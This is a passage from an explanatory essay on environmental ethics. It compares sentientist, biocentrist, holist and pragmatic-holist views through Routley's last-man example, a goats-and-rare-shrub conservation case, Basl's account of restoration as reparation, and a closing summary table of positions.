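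Holists often rely on an example Richard Routley gave in 1973. The last human survivor of a catastrophe arranges to destroy every other living thing. Many people think this would be wrong even though no human is left to suffer from it. To use the example against sentientists, we have to suppose the animals have died too, so that only plants and simpler organisms remain.

Even then, it is unclear whether the example counts against sentientism. Suppose the last man spends his remaining years smashing every telescope and violin instead. That also seems bad, but few people would say that he wrongs the violins. Perhaps we dislike his love of destruction in both cases. A holist can reply that destroying the forests seems much worse, even though his character is equally bad in both cases. For readers who share that judgment, the example still counts against sentientism.

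### Valuing ecosystems for the sake of others

We can also defend ecosystems by pointing out how many beings depend on them. We can call this *pragmatic holism*. On this view, we should manage forests and wetlands as wholes because the people and animals in them can't live well otherwise, even if a forest itself has no moral status. Nearly everyone agrees that some of those people and animals matter, so the view is compatible with either horn of the dilemma.

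The version limited to human beings is called *enlightened anthropocentrism*, and the philosopher Bryan Norton is one of its best-known defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its supporters think that duties to people are enough to justify environmental protection and may persuade the public more easily than a theory about the value of trees. The encyclopedia also describes a "cynical" variant. If people take better care of nature when they believe it matters for its own sake, then concern for human beings gives us a reason to encourage that belief, whether or not it is true, though the plan would probably work only if people didn't know about it.

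Pragmatic holism avoids most of the theoretical problems, but it makes an ecosystem's protection depend on whether people or animals need it. If an isolated marsh supports no animals and people have no use for it, a pragmatic holist has no grounds to object to draining it.

### What changes for conservation

Basl expects little environmental policy to depend on whether biocentrism is true, partly because people who disagree about moral status often want the same things. In his article on restoration, he notes that environmental ethicists generally agree that excessive human damage to the environment is wrong, at least without a good enough excuse, though they disagree about whom it wrongs. But he allows for exceptions when the aim is to restore a particular species or to make reparation for past damage.

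The law can also protect nature without settling the philosophical question, because a river, like a corporation, can have legal standing without having a welfare. Lawyers have cited Christopher Stone's proposal in successful arguments for granting legal personhood to rivers.

We can test Basl's claim with a hypothetical case in which feral goats on an uninhabited island are eating a shrub to extinction. The shrub grows nowhere else, no animal depends on it, and nobody expects to make a medicine from it. Rangers can shoot the goats or leave them alone.

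A sentientist will say that the goats count and the shrubs don't, so she will want to spare the goats unless people care very much about keeping the shrub. She will give the same answer whether she denies that shrubs have a welfare, as Singer does, or denies that their welfare matters, as Basl does.

A biocentrist gives moral weight to every shrub and every blade of grass the goats eat. Rarity doesn't give a shrub more welfare than a common weed has. If she thinks that saving plants can justify shooting goats, she should also think so on islands where the goats eat only weeds. If she ranks the interests of animals well above those of plants, as Attfield does, she will probably leave the goats alone. Either way, her biocentrism gives her no special reason to save a rare species.

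Rolston's holism does give such a reason, because the death of the last shrub ends a whole line of descent. Holism can therefore change what the rangers should do, even though the truth or falsity of biocentrism may not. The example supports Basl's general claim but also shows why restoring a particular species is an exception.

Most of the disagreement disappears if the shrub's roots hold together the soil in which thousands of seabirds dig their nests. Sentientists and pragmatic holists then have a strong reason to join the holists in controlling the goats. Real cases are often more like this one. But McShane warns that climate change is separating goals that used to go together. Plants may no longer be able to live where they once thrived, and saving a species may mean moving it somewhere that its arrival would disrupt. Conservationists then have to decide whether they care about the species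 or about the community it would join.

Reparation is Basl's other exception, and his article on restoration suggests it is narrow. Someone who has done wrong may owe the victim repayment, and may also owe an effort to correct whatever in his character led to the wrong. Basl imagines a pickpocket named Jack who has a change of heart. Jack stole only wallets without identification, so he can't repay anyone, but he can still learn to respect other people's property. Basl argues that people who have helped damage the environment are in a similar position. Restoring a damaged place can help them change the consumption habits that led to the damage, even if they don't know whom they wronged.

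Only repayment depends on moral status. If a mining company has stripped a hillside, an anthropocentrist will say the company owes something to the people who lived nearby, a sentientist will add the animals, and a holist may add the hillside's ecosystem. A biocentrist will want to add the plants, but those plants are dead. New seedlings would be different individuals, so on her view replanting the hillside can benefit them without repaying any of the plants the company destroyed.

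| Position | Premise denied | Holders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants have no interests | 2, and 1 with it | Singer, DeGrazia | Has to explain why a welfare requires feelings |
| Plants have a welfare that doesn't count | 1 | Basl | Has to explain why only some kinds of welfare count |
| Desires or agency can give status without feelings | 1 | DeGrazia allows a version as an amendment; Carlsmith leaves it open | A loose definition of desire lets thermostats back in |
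| Moral concern stops at living things | 2 (Attfield) or 3 (Taylor, early Varner) | Attfield, Taylor, early Varner | Has to explain why artifacts have no good of the same kind |
| Plants matter because they can be healthy or sick | 1, since welfare is no longer the reason | Some defenders of plants | Health may be teleological welfare under another name |
| Species or ecosystems matter directly | None in particular | Leopold, Rolston | May require killing animals to save a species |
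| Ecosystems matter because others depend on them | None in particular | Norton, where the others are human beings | Gives no protection to a place that nobody needs |
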